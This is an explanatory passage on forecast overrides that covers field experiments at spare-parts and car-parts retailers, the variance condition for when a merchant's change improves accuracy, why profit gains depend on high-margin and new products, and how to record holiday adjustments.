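Downward adjustments in weeks without a promotion also reduced the average error, from 0.70 to 0.66. Trapero and colleagues think that managers knew when a promotion had ended and lowered the forecast, while exponential smoothing carried the high sales forward. A forecaster makes the same correction when last year's comparison week contained a festival that has since moved. This correction may be easier to judge than an increase, because the high count to be removed is already in the data.

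### Overrides and profit

Companies want accurate forecasts to make money, but greater accuracy doesn't always raise profit. In *Profit Implications of Judgmental Adjustments to Forecast Inputs* (2025), Kesavan, Kushwaha and Steele report a large field experiment at a chain of spare-parts shops, where an algorithm used a demand forecast to decide how much stock to hold. Merchants could override the forecast for some products, while the algorithm ran without human intervention for others. Allowing overrides raised profitability by 4.92% on average.

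The experiment covered 17,476 products and 24 merchants, according to the study's web appendix, which also shows when an override improves accuracy. Let ε be the algorithm's error (its forecast minus true demand) and η the merchant's change. The variance of the error after the change is

var(ε + η) = var(ε) + var(η) + 2 cov(ε, η)

Changes to the algorithm's forecast add their own variance, var(η), to the error variance. They reduce the total only if they tend to offset the algorithm's error enough that cov(ε, η) is below −½ var(η). This is the rule that an adjustment helps if it is between zero and twice the true effect, averaged over many cases. At the spare-parts chain, var(η) was 2,361 and the covariance was −2,065, so the overrides lowered the error variance by 2 × 2,065 − 2,361, or about 1,768.

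The merchants overshot only slightly. The best share of each change to keep was 87%, which is the covariance, without its minus sign, divided by var(η). Reducing the changes to that share would have gained almost nothing, whereas the consumer-goods forecasters in the 2010 study did better with about half of each change.

The gain in accuracy was very uneven. The table gives the mean squared error of the forecasts, scaled by the number of shops.

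| Products | Algorithm alone | With overrides |
|---|---|---|
| High gross margin | 2.55 | 1.81 |
| Low gross margin | 2.18 | 2.69 |
| New | 5.98 | 2.35 |
| Established | 2.26 | 2.25 |

The increase for low-margin products was not statistically significant. Gross margin here means what a product earned in the previous year. The top tenth of products by this measure brought in 62% of total gross margin and about two thirds of the profit from overrides. The top fifth accounted for nearly all of the profit from overrides. In two of the lower tenths, overrides reduced profit.

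Profit can rise by 4.92% even when accuracy improves for only about half of the products, because profit depends mostly on a few products, while accuracy studies usually weight products equally or by their number of forecasts. Overrides can make forecasts for many cheap products slightly worse and still raise total profit. Merchants may also take more care when more money is at stake.

Overrides can also raise profit without measurably improving accuracy. They raised profit more for products from large suppliers than for those from small ones, although they did not significantly improve accuracy for either group. Forecasting too low can cost more than forecasting too high, because a customer with a broken car buys elsewhere if the part is missing, while an unsold part can be sold later.

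An earlier trial at a car-parts retailer had the opposite result. An algorithm chose products to remove from the shelves, and the company's buyers rejected more than half of its choices. George Mason University's *In an Algorithmic Workplace, How Can Humans Excel?* (2021) describes how Kushwaha and Kesavan had the retailer follow the buyers' vetoes in some shops and ignore them in others, chosen at random, for 12 months. Profit was 5.77% lower in the shops that followed the vetoes. For new products, however, the vetoes raised profit by more than 23%. The buyers could ask suppliers how a new part was selling, and the algorithm had little history to use.

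The total was negative because most of the products in that trial were mature or declining. Also, people in the later experiment changed a forecast and the algorithm still chose the stock, while in the earlier one they overruled the final decision.

In weekly counts, an event with no past data, such as a city's first marathon or a newly declared public holiday, is most like a new product. The merchants' results suggest that a person can improve the forecast most for such events. The tenth Thanksgiving in a well-recorded series is more like an established product.

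### Why the records say little about holidays

The forecasters in these companies chose which forecasts to change, so the results describe the occasions they picked, and the records don't show what would have happened if they had changed the other forecasts. Large changes succeeded because people made them when they had good information, so their success is not a reason to make small changes larger. The spare-parts experiment avoids part of this problem by comparing products with and without overrides, but the merchants still decided which forecasts to change and by how much.

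Lowering a sales forecast can also be partly self-fulfilling. A shop that lowers its forecast orders less, and it can't sell more than it has in stock, so recorded sales can end up closer to the lowered forecast than true demand was. This may explain some of the advantage of downward changes. It applies much less to counts of patients or travellers, who turn up whatever the forecast was.

Few of the records separate holidays from other reasons for adjusting forecasts. Forecasters at the four companies named promotions as the main reason, except at the pharmaceutical company. They also mentioned prices, the weather and stock levels. In a survey of 149 forecasters, 69% said their company recorded its reasons, but Fildes and Goodwin found that none of the four companies they observed did this effectively. Forecasters there could not explain their past changes from their own notes. The promotion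 marker in the household-goods data does not identify holidays either, so a Christmas promotion would be marked only as a promotion.

Holiday adjustments are probably less likely than other adjustments to move a forecast in the wrong direction, because the dates are certain and past years usually show whether the count rises or falls. They probably also carry a greater risk of counting the event twice if the baseline is year-over-year.

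An office can collect the missing evidence by recording whether the comparison week contained the same event, alongside the reason for each change. After a year, a hospital group with 20 clinics and ten public holidays would have 200 holiday forecasts to score, though the clinics would all share the same ten holidays.
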